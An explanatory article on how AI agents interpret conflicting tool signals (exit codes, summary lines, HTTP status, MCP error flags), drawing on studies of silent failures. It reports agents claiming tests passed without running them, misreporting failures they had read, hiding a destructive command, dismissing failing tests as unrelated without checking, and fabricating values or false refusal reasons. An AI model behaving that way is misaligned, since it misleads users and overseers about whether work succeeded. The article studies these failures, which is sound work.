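# How AI agents read conflicting tool output, and when they choose the convenient reading

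## What an agent sees after it runs a command

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It requests an action through a tool, such as running a command, then reads the result and decides what to do next. Tool output is everything the tool call returns, including any status, text, data or error messages. It usually contains more than one sign of how the command went, and these signs can disagree. An agent that relies on the wrong one may hand over broken work as finished or try to fix something that already works.

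Take an agent that has just fixed a bug in the code of an online shop and wants to check the fix. The project has twelve tests, small programs that each check one behaviour, and the agent runs them with pytest, a test runner for the Python language. Test logs can be long, so it asks for the last three lines only:

```
$ pytest | tail -3
=================== short test summary info ===================
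FAILED tests/test_cart.py::test_discount - assert 90 == 100
================= 1 failed, 11 passed in 0.81s ================
[exit code: 0]
```

The vertical bar is a pipe, which sends the output of the command on its left to the command on its right. Here the command on the right is `tail -3`, which prints only the last three lines. Those lines show a failed test. The exit code appears below them. It is a number that a program returns when it ends, and by convention 0 means success and anything else means failure.

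The test runner, `tail` and the shell all worked as designed. The test runner ended with exit code 1, which means some tests failed, according to pytest's *Exit codes*. The `tail` command ended with 0 because it had printed its three lines. The shell, the program that interprets commands, received both codes but returned only one. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, a page of the Bash shell manual, a pipeline's exit status is that of its last command unless the user has switched on an option named `pipefail`. With that option on, the shell returns the code of the rightmost command that failed, which in this case is pytest's 1. The option dates from 1998. Weeks, in *Add set -o pipefail*, asked the maintainers of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems to adopt it, arguing that most pipelines in scripts need every command to succeed, not only the last.

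Agents do write commands of this form. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, had two Claude models fix bugs in an open-source project whose instruction file gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed. The command ran no tests and ended with an error. In 64 of 80 runs, the agent made at least one such empty test call. Claude Code, the program that executed the agent's commands, flagged none of these calls as errors, because every run that used the command had piped its output through `tail` or `head`. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing. Still, 76 of the 78 runs that used the old path went on to run real tests.

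### From call to next action

The model in an agent only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, runs the commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions and the user's request and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a request for a tool call or a final message to the user, which ends the turn. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Whether work continues after a test run therefore depends largely on how the model interprets the output.

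Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, write the same loop formally. At step *t* the agent produces a thought *z<sub>t</sub>* and an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, and the environment returns feedback *y<sub>t</sub>*. A whole run is then

τ = [I, (z₁, a₁, y₁), …, (z_T, a_T, y_T), P],

where *I* is the task and *P* the final set of code changes. For an action that executes code, the feedback is a triple: standard output, standard error and exit code. The notation has no separate place for how the agent interpreted *y<sub>t</sub>*. An observer has to infer that from the next thought, if the agent wrote one down, and from the next action.

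An agent can misread a result early in a run and see no sign of the mistake until many steps later. *Failure as a Process* (2026) gives an example in which an agent tried at step 2 to change into a project's folder. The command failed and printed nothing, and the agent took the empty output for success. It then built a website in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version-control program git reported that the folder was not a repository.

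The harness also affects what the agent can read. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) caps output at 30,000 characters and, when a log exceeds the cap, keeps the first 10,000 and the last 10,000. This preserves a test runner's closing lines but may remove an error message halfway through the log. According to Bolin, once a conversation in Codex passes a length limit, the harness replaces it with a smaller list of items that represents what happened so far. The agent may therefore no longer have the original test log when it writes its final message.

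### The signals and who writes them

The content of a tool output is the data or text the agent wanted from the call. The status flag is a separate field that indicates whether the call succeeded, such as an exit code or HTTP status. A summary line like "11 passed" looks like a status flag but is part of the content.

| Signal | Who or what writes it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code | The program that ended; for a pipeline, the shell picks whose code to return | Whether that program ended in a way its developers count as success |
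| Standard output | The program | The results it printed, as far as the harness passes them on |
| Standard error | The program | Problems and progress it met along the way |
| Summary line | The program, usually at the end of its output | The overall result for the items it processed |
| HTTP status | The server that answered a web request | Whether the server completed the request |
| `isError` field | The developer's tool code, or the software kit around it | Whether that code treated the call as failed |

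*Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a design that runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes, and it explains the Unix conventions behind the first three rows. A program writes its results to standard output and its diagnostics to standard error, which keeps warnings out of the results. Its exit status is a number from 0 to 255 that goes to the parent process, which started the program. In the piped test run, pytest's parent is the shell, and the harness receives only what the shell returns.

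An exit code gives little detail even when it comes from the right program. pytest has seven exit codes. Code 5 means that it collected no tests, and code 6 means that the run produced more warnings than the user allows, so a suite in which every test passes can still end with a non-zero code. A code of 0 covers only the tests that pytest collected. If the agent starts a command in the background, Bash returns 0 without waiting for the command to finish.

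According to GNU's documentation, a plain pipe carries only standard output, so error messages bypass the second command unless the user redirects them. This often helps the agent, because `tail` doesn't cut messages sent to standard error. But an agent can also discard those messages. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5 discarded standard error in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the outdated test path. Harnesses also present the streams differently. The format that Microsoft documents for shell tools has separate fields for standard output, standard error and the outcome, which includes the exit code. The experiments in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) gave the model an exit code and then the output, where a typical summary line read "5 passed in 0.74s".

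When a tool fetches something over the web, the response includes an HTTP status code. MDN's *HTTP response status codes* says these codes indicate whether a specific request has completed successfully: 200 to 299 mean success, 400 to 499 mean a client error, and 500 to 599 mean a server error. http.dev's *HTTP Status Codes* points out that software receiving a response acts on the code regardless of what the body contains. If an agent asks a build server for last night's test report, a status of 200 means that the server delivered the report, but the report may still list a failed test.

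The last row of the table covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the current version, Model Context Protocol (2026). That version, dated 28 July 2026, reports errors in two ways, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that does not exist, or that the server broke down. A tool execution error means that the tool received the call but could not carry it out, for instance because a date was in the past or a service was down. These errors arrive as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in the text.

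The channel that reports a failure affects whether the model learns of it. Under the specification, the client program *should* pass tool execution errors to the model and *may* pass on protocol errors. The TypeScript kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes a protocol error as one the model never sees. This is why the maintainers accepted a proposal, Model Context Protocol's *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, to report badly formed arguments in the tool result, where the model can read the error and try again.

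A true value of `isError` is fairly informative, since some code had to detect a failure and mark it, but a false value is weaker evidence of success. The field is optional in Model Context Protocol's *CallToolResult*, and software treats a missing value as success. The TypeScript kit sets the flag automatically if a tool's code crashes, but if the code catches the problem and returns a message describing it, the flag isn't set unless the developer's code sets it. The equivalent field in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* is also optional, and the developer's own program fills it in. A single result can also contain several signals that conflict. For example, an MCP tool that runs shell commands could return the shop's test log with `isError` false because the tool worked, an exit code of 0 because `tail` worked, and a summary line showing one failure.

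Two signals conflict when, read as answers to the same question, one means yes and the other means no. Each may still be accurate about something. In the piped run, the 0 is correct for `tail` and misleads only if the agent uses it to decide whether the tests passed. A signalled failure is one that the status flag reports. An unsignalled failure, like this one, comes with a flag that indicates success. Several research groups have measured how agents respond to unsignalled failures.

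### Four ways to get the result wrong

Suppose that after the run above, the agent tells its user that all tests pass. This is false, and at least four different failures could have led the agent to say it.

The agent may have made a *parsing error*, a misreading caused by how the output is laid out, cut or worded, regardless of which result the reader expects or prefers. The line "exit code: 0" appears directly below pytest's summary and doesn't mention `tail`, so the agent takes it for pytest's exit code. The same confusion can produce false alarms. If all twelve tests pass and the agent runs `pytest | grep FAILED`, the search command `grep` finds no matching line and ends with exit code 1. An agent that attributes this code to pytest will look for a bug that doesn't exist.

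In an *expectation-driven reading*, the agent's interpretation is biased towards what it already thought likely. Suppose the project's notes describe `test_discount` as unreliable. When the test fails, the agent sees its name, blames the known unreliability and never reads the message, which shows a price of 90 where the test expected 100. Prior knowledge is often a good guide, but the agent's mistake is giving it too much weight against the evidence at hand. Expectations can also bias an agent towards bad news, as when an agent that doubts its own fix dismisses a clean test run as a fluke.

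A *motivated reading* favours the result that suits the reader, such as the one that lets the task end. Suppose a test command returns exit code 0 but prints "1 failed", and the agent goes by the exit code. In another run, all twelve tests pass but pytest exits with code 6 because of too many warnings, and the agent goes by the summary line. Each choice is defensible on its own, but together they suggest that the agent picks whichever signal lets it stop. "Motivated" describes this pattern of behaviour and does not assume that the agent has feelings or wishes. It can be hard to tell a motivated reading from an expectation-driven one in a single run, because an agent that has just written a fix may both expect success and be able to finish if it reports success. Separating the two takes experiments that vary what the agent expects while holding constant which result lets it finish, or the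 reverse.

In a *misreport*, the agent tells the user something different from what it read. For example, it notes in its reasoning that `test_discount` still fails, then tells the user that all the tests pass. Clearer tool output would not have helped, because the agent had already read that the test failed. An agent can also report a result without having read one. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with their command logs and counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or said almost nothing about its edits. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of eighteen runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the fourteen configurations never did. The count does not show how many of those seven runs involved a false claim about tests.

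## How signals come to disagree, and how much each should count

Tools often produce conflicting signals through no fault of the agent. A program may return a success code after doing nothing, and a web server may send an error page with a status of 200. How much a signal should count depends on how often it is right. An exit code straight from a test runner is very reliable, but one from the next program in a pipe can be worthless as evidence about the tests.

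### Exit codes that hide a failure

When a pipe replaces the test runner's exit code with that of `tail`, the output text may still show the problem. In all 40 runs that Mehtiyev and colleagues made with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the outdated test command, the first empty test call printed that the folder did not exist and that no tests had run. In another project, where the instruction file named a source folder that had moved, Claude Code flagged the missing folder in 33 of 55 runs, whereas it had flagged none of the empty test calls. Whether similar mistakes produce a warning can therefore depend on the command.

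A script can also lose a status without any pipe. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which covers an audit of an agent harness, lists several checks that could not report a failure. One test stored a program's exit code but never checked it. The test checked only that every item in one section of the program's output belonged to an expected set. A program that crashed printed nothing, so there were no items to fail the check and the test passed. In another case, an earlier step in a build pipeline failed and ended the job before the type-checking step could run, yet every job showed green.

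Sometimes the test runner itself returns 0 without running any tests. In April 2026 a user reported such a case to the maintainers of Microsoft's CMake Tools extension (issue 4915). Explyt, which sells a coding agent, quotes the exchange. GitHub's Copilot agent had called `ctest`, the CMake build system's test driver, with a test name that matched no test. `ctest` ran zero tests and returned 0, and the agent told the user that all tests passed. A maintainer explained that `ctest` returns 0 "both when tests pass and when no tests match", so the agent could not tell the two cases apart. The maintainers then changed the tool. Two months earlier, Microsoft (2026) had listed a tool for running CTest tests among those that Copilot Chat could use to make its C++ work more accurate and reliable.

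`ctest` was working as documented. According to CMake's *CTest Command-Line Reference*, an empty run is normal on the command line unless the user adds `--no-tests=error`, whereas `ctest` scripts treat it as an error by default. The contributor who proposed a setting for the lenient behaviour, in Kitware's *CTest*, pointed out that some valid configurations contain no tests, because the number of tests can depend on the platform or on project settings. At the time, `ctest` returned 255 for both an empty run and a failed test, so build servers could not distinguish them. An agent that expects every test runner to signal an empty run with a separate code, as pytest does, will misread `ctest`.

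Explyt's collection of bug reports includes a similar failure outside testing, in which a copy command on Windows failed silently and Claude Code told the user that the file had been saved. Explyt also warns about cached builds. Gradle and Maven, two Java build tools, report success from a cache if their inputs have not changed, so an agent that edited the wrong copy of a file may see a successful build that never included its edit.

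### Web services that drop part of a query

A web service may accept a request, ignore part of it and return a normal-looking result. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made four calls to a commercial service for finding people by job level and company size. The calls differed only in the spelling and format of two values, and all four returned HTTP 200 with no error field.

| Call | Seniority | Employee range | Results | What the service did |
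|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 | Applied both filters |
| 2 | `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 | Matched nothing, because its own term is `vp` |
| 3 | `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 | Dropped the size filter |
| 4 | `vp` | omitted | 160,884 | Applied the only filter it received |

Call 2's result looks like evidence that companies of this size have no vice presidents. Call 3 returns a large, plausible number, and only its match with call 4 shows that the service did not apply the size filter. Li and colleagues consider the dropped filter more dangerous than the empty result, because a careful reader might at least be suspicious of a zero.

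They then automated the comparison. For each parameter, they made one call without it, one with a valid value, and one with a slightly altered value, such as a synonym or a different date format. If the altered value gave the same result as the valid one, the service had interpreted it correctly, and if it gave the same result as no value, the service had dropped it. They scored 219 altered values across 27 vendors.

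The best predictor of a silent failure was how the vendor had published the parameter's allowed values. Some vendors declare them in a schema, a description of the interface that software can check calls against, and others only mention them in prose for human readers. Excluding values that services interpreted correctly, all 111 altered values that broke a schema rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently. This happened because the calls went through a gateway that checked them against the schema. It caught 110 of the 111 before they reached the vendor, but it could not enforce rules that the schema didn't contain. In 2,501 public API descriptions, only 15.2% of parameters had any schema rule of this kind.

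The figure of 44 in 61 covers only cheap, read-only services available through one gateway, Monid, so it is not a failure rate for web services in general. The researchers are affiliated with the company that runs Monid. They also excluded parameters for which they could not construct a valid call.

Li and colleagues also gave twelve language models ordinary search tasks. One parameter's description included only one example of an accepted value, and in all 88 attempts the models chose a value that the service did not recognise. When the description listed every accepted value, they failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. In another experiment, the models could read the result and try again, and 94 runs ended with zero rows. The model tried a different value in 11 of those runs but never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs it told the user that no matching records existed, usually without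 a caveat, and in 12% it made up a figure.

Comparing results does not catch every mismatch. A car-search service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, all 23 calls searched for used ones. The service handled the requests correctly and returned 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind. An agent can notice this error only by comparing its query with the task.

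### Web pages that arrive without their content

Agents also fetch ordinary web pages, where a status of 200 is supposed to mean that the page arrived. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Shuyang Zhang, 2026) tested this on 10,307 addresses in October 2026. A simple client downloaded each page, and for most addresses a full browser also loaded the page and ran its scripts for comparison. Of 7,293 real pages, 60.2% returned 200 to the simple client, but 20.9% of those responses lacked the page's main content. Many were shells, which contain menus and a footer but need a script to load the main text. Others were bot checks, block pages, error messages or the site's homepage instead of the article.

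A language model assigned these labels, and it was somewhat too strict. A reviewed sample of Zhang's held-out test data lowered the estimate from 25.5% to 20.0%, so one page in five is a reasonable summary. The share was 9.8% for pages that sites list specifically for language models and 26.3% for the 10,000 most popular sites. Zhang also requested a random, non-existent address on each site, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a 200 status code.

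A status code can also indicate failure when the page is available. About a fifth of all pages returned a refusal code such as 403 to the simple client, but 43.5% of those returned a 200 to the browser. When an agent gets a 403, the page may still be available through a different client.

Simple checks on the response detect most unusable pages. In the reviewed sample, text length alone found 76% of them and wrongly flagged 7% of good pages. The best combination of checks found 86% and wrongly flagged about 6%. It flagged a response if it had fewer than 930 characters, if it closely resembled the site's response to a random address, or if a deep link had redirected to the homepage. A trained text classifier found 91% but wrongly flagged 13% of good pages. Qwen3-32B, a general language model, found only 57% when asked what kind of page it was reading, and it mistook most shells for content.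 Agents that rely on their own impression of a page may have the same weakness, though newer models could well do better.

These errors can distort an agent's conclusions as well as its reading of single pages. Zhang checked whether web pages cited in 2023 still supported the claims they were cited for. When Zhang counted every 200 response as the real page, 21.9% of previously supported claims appeared to have lost their support. After Zhang removed the unusable responses, the figure was 5.8%.

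### Exit codes read at the source

The exit code works very well when it comes from the right program. *SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds coding exercises from past bug fixes, which requires checking whether each project's tests passed. Log formats differ so much between projects that each would have needed its own parser. Instead, the scripts save the exit code on the line directly after the test command, so that no later command can overwrite it, and print it next to a fixed marker.

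To check the method, the researchers read 2,085 test reports by hand from twelve projects in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The exit code agreed with the human judgement in every report. If the reports were independent, the true rate of disagreement would be below roughly 0.15% with 95% confidence. They were not fully independent, because each test setup contributed one run before the fix and one after, and many setups were for the same bugs. The researchers also excluded 9 runs that produced no valid exit code and 24 whose environment failed to build. The result supports trusting an exit code that exists and comes from the test command.

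A non-zero exit code does not show what went wrong, however. Guo and colleagues also used exit codes to find bugs whose tests failed before the fix and passed after it. In 60 of the 778 cases selected this way, the code before the fix was non-zero because the tests had not run at all. Some, for instance, imported a function that the fix would add. An agent that sees a non-zero code should still read the error message before it changes the program.

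A correct exit code also doesn't show that the tests were any good. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, success on an agent's own tests barely predicted success on hidden acceptance tests. The exit code may have reported the agent's test results accurately, but the user mostly wants to know whether the feature works.

### Combining signals with Bayes' rule

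A careful reader can combine several signals with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in its odds form. The odds of passing are the probability that the tests pass divided by the probability that they fail. After the reader sees a signal *S*, the odds become

P(pass | S) / P(fail | S) = [P(pass) / P(fail)] × [P(S | pass) / P(S | fail)].

The last factor is the signal's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the tests pass divided by its probability if they fail. The signal favours passing if the ratio is above 1 and failing if it is below 1.

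Suppose the online shop now has several packages, and a script runs each package's tests in turn. The agent's fixes have passed all tests 60% of the time, so the prior odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. This time the script exits with a non-zero code, but the last line of output reads "all passed". A non-zero code has probability 0.03 if all tests pass, perhaps because of a limit on warnings, and 0.98 if any fail. The line "all passed" has probability 0.95 if all tests pass. If any fail, it has probability 0.15, because it may describe only the last package.

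| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of passing | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Non-zero exit code | 0.03 / 0.98 ≈ 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.04 |
| "all passed" as well | 0.95 / 0.15 ≈ 6.3 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

If a test run prints "all passed" but exits with a non-zero code, the tests probably failed. The exit code should count for more because a passing run rarely gives a non-zero code, while a failing run prints "all passed" fairly often. These probabilities are only illustrative, and a less reliable exit code or a more reliable summary line could change the answer.

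Now suppose the agent pipes the output through `tail` and receives a 0. `tail` almost always exits with 0, whether the tests pass or fail, so the probability of a 0 might be 0.99 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99/0.99 = 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. An agent that mistakes this 0 for the test script's exit code will instead use a ratio of 0.97/0.02 = 48.5. Its confidence will rise from 60% to about 99% before it reads any of the text, even though the 0 is not evidence either way.

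In several of the failures described above, the tool gives the same output whatever the truth is. If a test name matches nothing, `ctest` returns 0 whether or not the code works. The people-search service returns zero rows for an unrecognised job level whether or not such people exist. Alarms can be uninformative in the same way. One test in *Bounded Loops* failed on every run because it checked whether a file had changed but used the one filename that the change detector ignored.

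Many signals lie somewhere in between. Since 13.1% of sites return 200 for a page that does not exist, a 200 multiplies the odds that the page exists by at most about 1/0.131, or 7.6, on a typical site in that sample. A flag from Shuyang Zhang's combination of simple checks multiplies the odds that a page is unusable by about 15. A flag from Zhang's text classifier multiplies them by only about 7, because the classifier has more false alarms. If one page in five is unusable, a flag from the simple checks raises the probability that a given page is unusable to roughly 80%, and a clean result lowers it to about 4%.

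Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the signals are independent once the true result is known. Otherwise the second ratio has to take the first signal into account:

P(S₁, S₂ | pass) = P(S₁ | pass) × P(S₂ | S₁, pass),

and likewise for failing. Imagine that the shop's test tool also returns a field `"tests": "passed"`, which it fills in by searching the output for "all passed". Once the agent has seen the line, the field is certain to follow, whether the tests passed or failed. Its likelihood ratio is 1. If the agent counts it as a second piece of good news, it multiplies by 6.3 twice, and the probability of passing rises from 0.23 to 0.65. Copies of one signal have then outvoted a much better one.

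### Costs, and when to check again

A probability of 0.65 would still not be enough to report success if a mistake is expensive. Suppose that a false success, in which the agent reports passing tests although some fail, costs ten times as much as a false alarm, in which it reports a failure although they all pass. With *p* as the probability of passing and the cost of a false alarm as the unit, reporting success has an expected cost of 10(1 − *p*), and reporting failure has an expected cost of *p*. Success is the cheaper report when

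*p* > 10(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 10/11 ≈ 0.91.

This threshold equals odds of 10 to 1. The conflicting signals in the example gave odds of 0.29 to 1, so the agent should report a failure. Even if "all passed" were the agent's only evidence, the odds would be 1.5 × 6.3 = 9.5 to 1, just short of the threshold.

The agent can often run another check before it reports anything. A check that is always right removes the expected loss from guessing, which is the smaller of *p* and 10(1 − *p*) if a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. When a false alarm wastes ten minutes of someone's time, the check is worth running if it takes less than about two minutes at *p* = 0.23, nine minutes at *p* = 0.905 (close to the threshold), or one minute at *p* = 0.99.

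A check has no value if none of its possible results would change the report. Starting from odds of 0.29, good news must have a likelihood ratio above 34 to raise the odds past the threshold, so a second summary line with a ratio of 6.3 isn't enough, even if it is independent. Rerunning the command may not help either, because if a limit on warnings caused the non-zero code, the command will return it again. It is better to find out which package failed, or to read the full log.

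Useful checks often take little effort. Li and colleagues recommend repeating a suspicious query without its filter. This exposes a dropped filter immediately, because the two counts match. It is less decisive when the filtered query returned nothing, because the unfiltered query would return plenty of rows whether or not the zero was genuine. In that case, the agent also needs to try a filter value that it knows the service accepts.

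Agents sometimes skip easy checks. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with one of the agent's own tests failing, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. The agents could have verified this by running the same test on the code as it was at the start of the stage, but they did so in only 23 of the 321.

Loading a page in a full browser took a median of 19.7 seconds in Shuyang Zhang's data, against 1.6 for a simple download. Zhang compared several policies on 920 pages that had returned HTTP status 200. Never using the browser took an average of 2.5 seconds per page and passed on unusable content for 25.7% of pages. Using it for every page took 20.6 seconds. Using it only when the simple checks raised a flag took 5.8 seconds and cut the share of pages with undetected unusable content to 7.8%. This policy also recovered slightly more usable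 pages than always using the browser, because some sites served their content only to the simple client.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

The calculation depends on how often each signal is wrong. Guo and colleagues found this by reading test reports, but an agent may have no checked examples to learn from. Statisticians can instead estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement among several sources. Yuchen Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested this method on security software whose outputs contradict each other.

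The task was to classify records of network traffic as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. Four detection tools each gave a verdict, and a language model or a fixed rule combined the verdicts. Zhang corrupted one to three of the tools so that the corrupted ones all gave the same wrong answer, labeling attacks as "benign" and harmless traffic as some kind of attack.

If the accuracy of each tool is known, a weighted vote is the natural way to combine them. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition. For a yes-or-no question, a tool that is right with probability *a* whichever answer is true gets the weight

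*w* = log(*a* / (1 − *a*)).

This weighting is optimal if the tools err independently. Zhang's rule-based detector had an accuracy of 0.993, which corresponds to a weight of about 5.0, and the weakest detector had an accuracy of 0.813, or a weight of about 1.5. The rule-based detector would therefore outvote three detectors as weak as that one. Zhang capped the weights at 8 to keep a nearly perfect detector from getting an unlimited weight.

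The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each tool's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with a guess at each item's true label, such as the majority answer. Treating those guesses as correct, it counts how often each tool gives each answer for each true label. It then uses these error rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probable labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. A tool that often disagrees with the others ends up with a low estimated accuracy. Zhang started the method from error rates measured before the corruption, which gave the method an advantage.

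The table shows the share of correct verdicts when the same tools stayed corrupted throughout. The language models had to choose a verdict using only the tools' outputs, and abstaining counted as an error.

| Method | No tool corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Vote weighted by earlier error rates | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Dawid–Skene | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
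| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Equal vote plus independent check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Dawid–Skene handled one bad tool perfectly but failed when half of the tools were wrong in the same way. It relies on agreement alone, so it couldn't distinguish two tools that shared an error from two that were both right, and it trusted the corrupted pair almost completely. It did better when the corruption moved from tool to tool, scoring 0.84 with two corrupted tools per record, because no single pair was consistently wrong.

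The last method in the table counts all tools equally and uses their votes only to find the leading candidates. It then compares the raw traffic data, which was not corrupted, with known examples and picks the candidate the comparison supports, or abstains if it supports neither. Adding reliability weights lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.77 with two corrupted tools, because the weights often eliminated the right answer before this check.

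These results are favorable to the independent check because it was always right on its own in the main experiment. When Zhang mislabelled 5% to 30% of the known examples, the check's accuracy fell to between 0.90 and 0.59. With at most one corrupted tool, using the check to test the candidates then repeated its mistakes and sometimes overruled four correct tools. Counting the check as a fifth vote instead kept accuracy at 0.98 or above in those conditions. With two or more corrupted tools, testing the candidates still worked better.

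The language models did little more than count tools. When they abstained on corrupted evidence, 94% of their explanations cited a conflict between tools, even where three of the four agreed. When they adopted the wrong answer, 95% cited how many tools supported it. They also struggled when uncorrupted tools disagreed. On 300 such records, Llama abstained 63% of the time, although the weighted vote was at least 99% accurate.

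Double counting also occurred in a pilot run in which Zhang gave the model an overall probability that a program had calculated from the four verdicts. The probability looked like new evidence but only repeated what the tools had reported. When three tools were corrupted, the model followed the wrong majority on nearly every record.

In an earlier version of the method, the model adopted the corrupted answer in 307 cases that the program had passed to it for a decision, even though the independent check supported the right answer in every one. The model cited the check as support for the wrong answer in 88% of its explanations. Zhang then replaced the numerical scores with plain statements of which attack the check supported, and Qwen got every record right. Zhang made this change in response to failures on the test data, and therefore treats the improvement as a hypothesis.

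The models in this study had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and are far weaker than current frontier agents, which may weigh conflicting tools more sensibly. But a stronger model would not fix the estimate based on agreement. If most of the signals share the same error, their agreement cannot reveal it, and the agent needs evidence from another source.

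## When the status flag says success and the content does not

An account service can answer a request for a bank balance with `status: ok` and the value `#Zx!!`. An agent that relies on the flag may pass this string to the customer or invent a plausible balance to replace it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model does either when a tool returns nothing it can use.

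### Unusable results under a success flag

The researchers wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional systems, including banking, HR, flights and medical results. Each question could be answered only with an exact value from a tool, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The model had to call the tool on its first turn and could call it again on the next two, but every call returned the same unusable result. The questions were split evenly among eight types of failure, 128 for each. Two types came with `status: error` and six with `status: ok`.

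A second model then gave each response one of four labels. It had the tool's result and the description of the tool's purpose, so it could check any reason given in the response for withholding the value.

| Label | What the response does | Example for the balance `#Zx!!` |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value and blames the failed result | The service returned an unreadable value |
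| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value and gives a false reason | "I am not able to access account balances" |
| Hedged | Passes on a value with a warning | The balance appears to be `#Zx!!`, which may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | Passes on a value without a warning | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is `#Zx!!` |

Sethi and colleagues call a response dishonest, regardless of intent, if it misstates the value (a fabrication) or the reason the value is missing (an unfaithful refusal). The main results cover 688 of the questions. They exclude the other 336, which asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, because a refusal on those grounds would have been true.

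The table shows results for gemini-2.5-flash, a Google model from 2025. Its system prompt, which the researchers call the deployment prompt, told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Each row covers 86 questions.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error (HTTP 500) | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
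| No data, such as a null | ok | 8.1% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

The model gave dishonest answers in 18.8% of attempts when the tool returned a success flag, and in none of 172 attempts when the tool reported its own failure. Only one of the study's 5,111 responses relayed a value with a warning.

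Redacted and corrupted values probably mislead agents more than missing ones because they occupy the field where the answer belongs. An agent that checks whether the field contains something will find that it does, and the status flag indicates success, so the agent has to notice that the string can't be a balance. A response that breaks off before the value leaves nothing to copy. Sethi and colleagues offer this explanation without testing it separately, but redaction and corruption also had the two highest rates under the three other prompts for which they give a breakdown. The order of the remaining types changed from prompt to prompt.

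The headline fabrication rates, including the 45.3%, count both replies that invent a balance and replies that give the balance as `[REDACTED]`, so 45.3% is not the share of customers who would have received an invented balance. An invented $4,182.30 is much more harmful than `[REDACTED]`, which most readers would recognize as an error, because nothing in the reply shows that the amount is false.

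Sethi and colleagues conclude that signalling accounts for almost all of the variation, which goes somewhat further than their design supports. The status flag and the content changed together, and no question paired `status: error` with `[REDACTED]` or with a valid balance, so the experiment can't isolate the flag's effect. Under the same success flag, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 45.3% depending on the content. A success flag with visibly missing data did only modest harm, and the worst results came when the flag and a filled field both indicated success.

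The instruction to use the returned value explains only part of the problem, since 14.1% of responses were dishonest with it and 10.2% without it. The researchers also read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none included instructions for when a tool fails. With the prompt from one of these frameworks, CrewAI, 24.7% of responses were dishonest, although that run used a simpler procedure and a different set of questions. Adding an instruction to state, before answering, whether retrieval had worked reduced the rate from 14.1% to 0.9%.

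These figures come from stub tools, small programs that always return the same prepared result. They show how a model treats a given output, but don't measure how often real tools produce such outputs. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain from agent to wrapper to web service to tool, which a stub can't reproduce. Every result in the main test was unusable, so the test could not detect a model that wrongly rejects good data. The judge came from the same model family as the model under test, and one person checked its labels on 30 sampled responses. Three further models, all small or from 2025, also fabricated 6 to 17 percentage points more often under the deployment prompt than without its instruction.

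### Other models and other prompts

A similar experiment found a much higher rate, partly because it counted more kinds of reply as fabrications. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models (two versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3) tool results with a status of 200 and an empty list, a null, an unknown error code or a fragment of a record. Singh classed 56.6% of 396 valid responses as fabrications, including replies such as "no transactions found" when the tool had returned an empty list.

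An empty list may mean that there are no matching records or that the query went wrong, as with the people-search service that Li and colleagues tested. The most accurate reply would say that the search returned nothing, without claiming that no matching records exist. Singh's labels penalise agents that confuse the two, but the error is less serious than making up a transaction.

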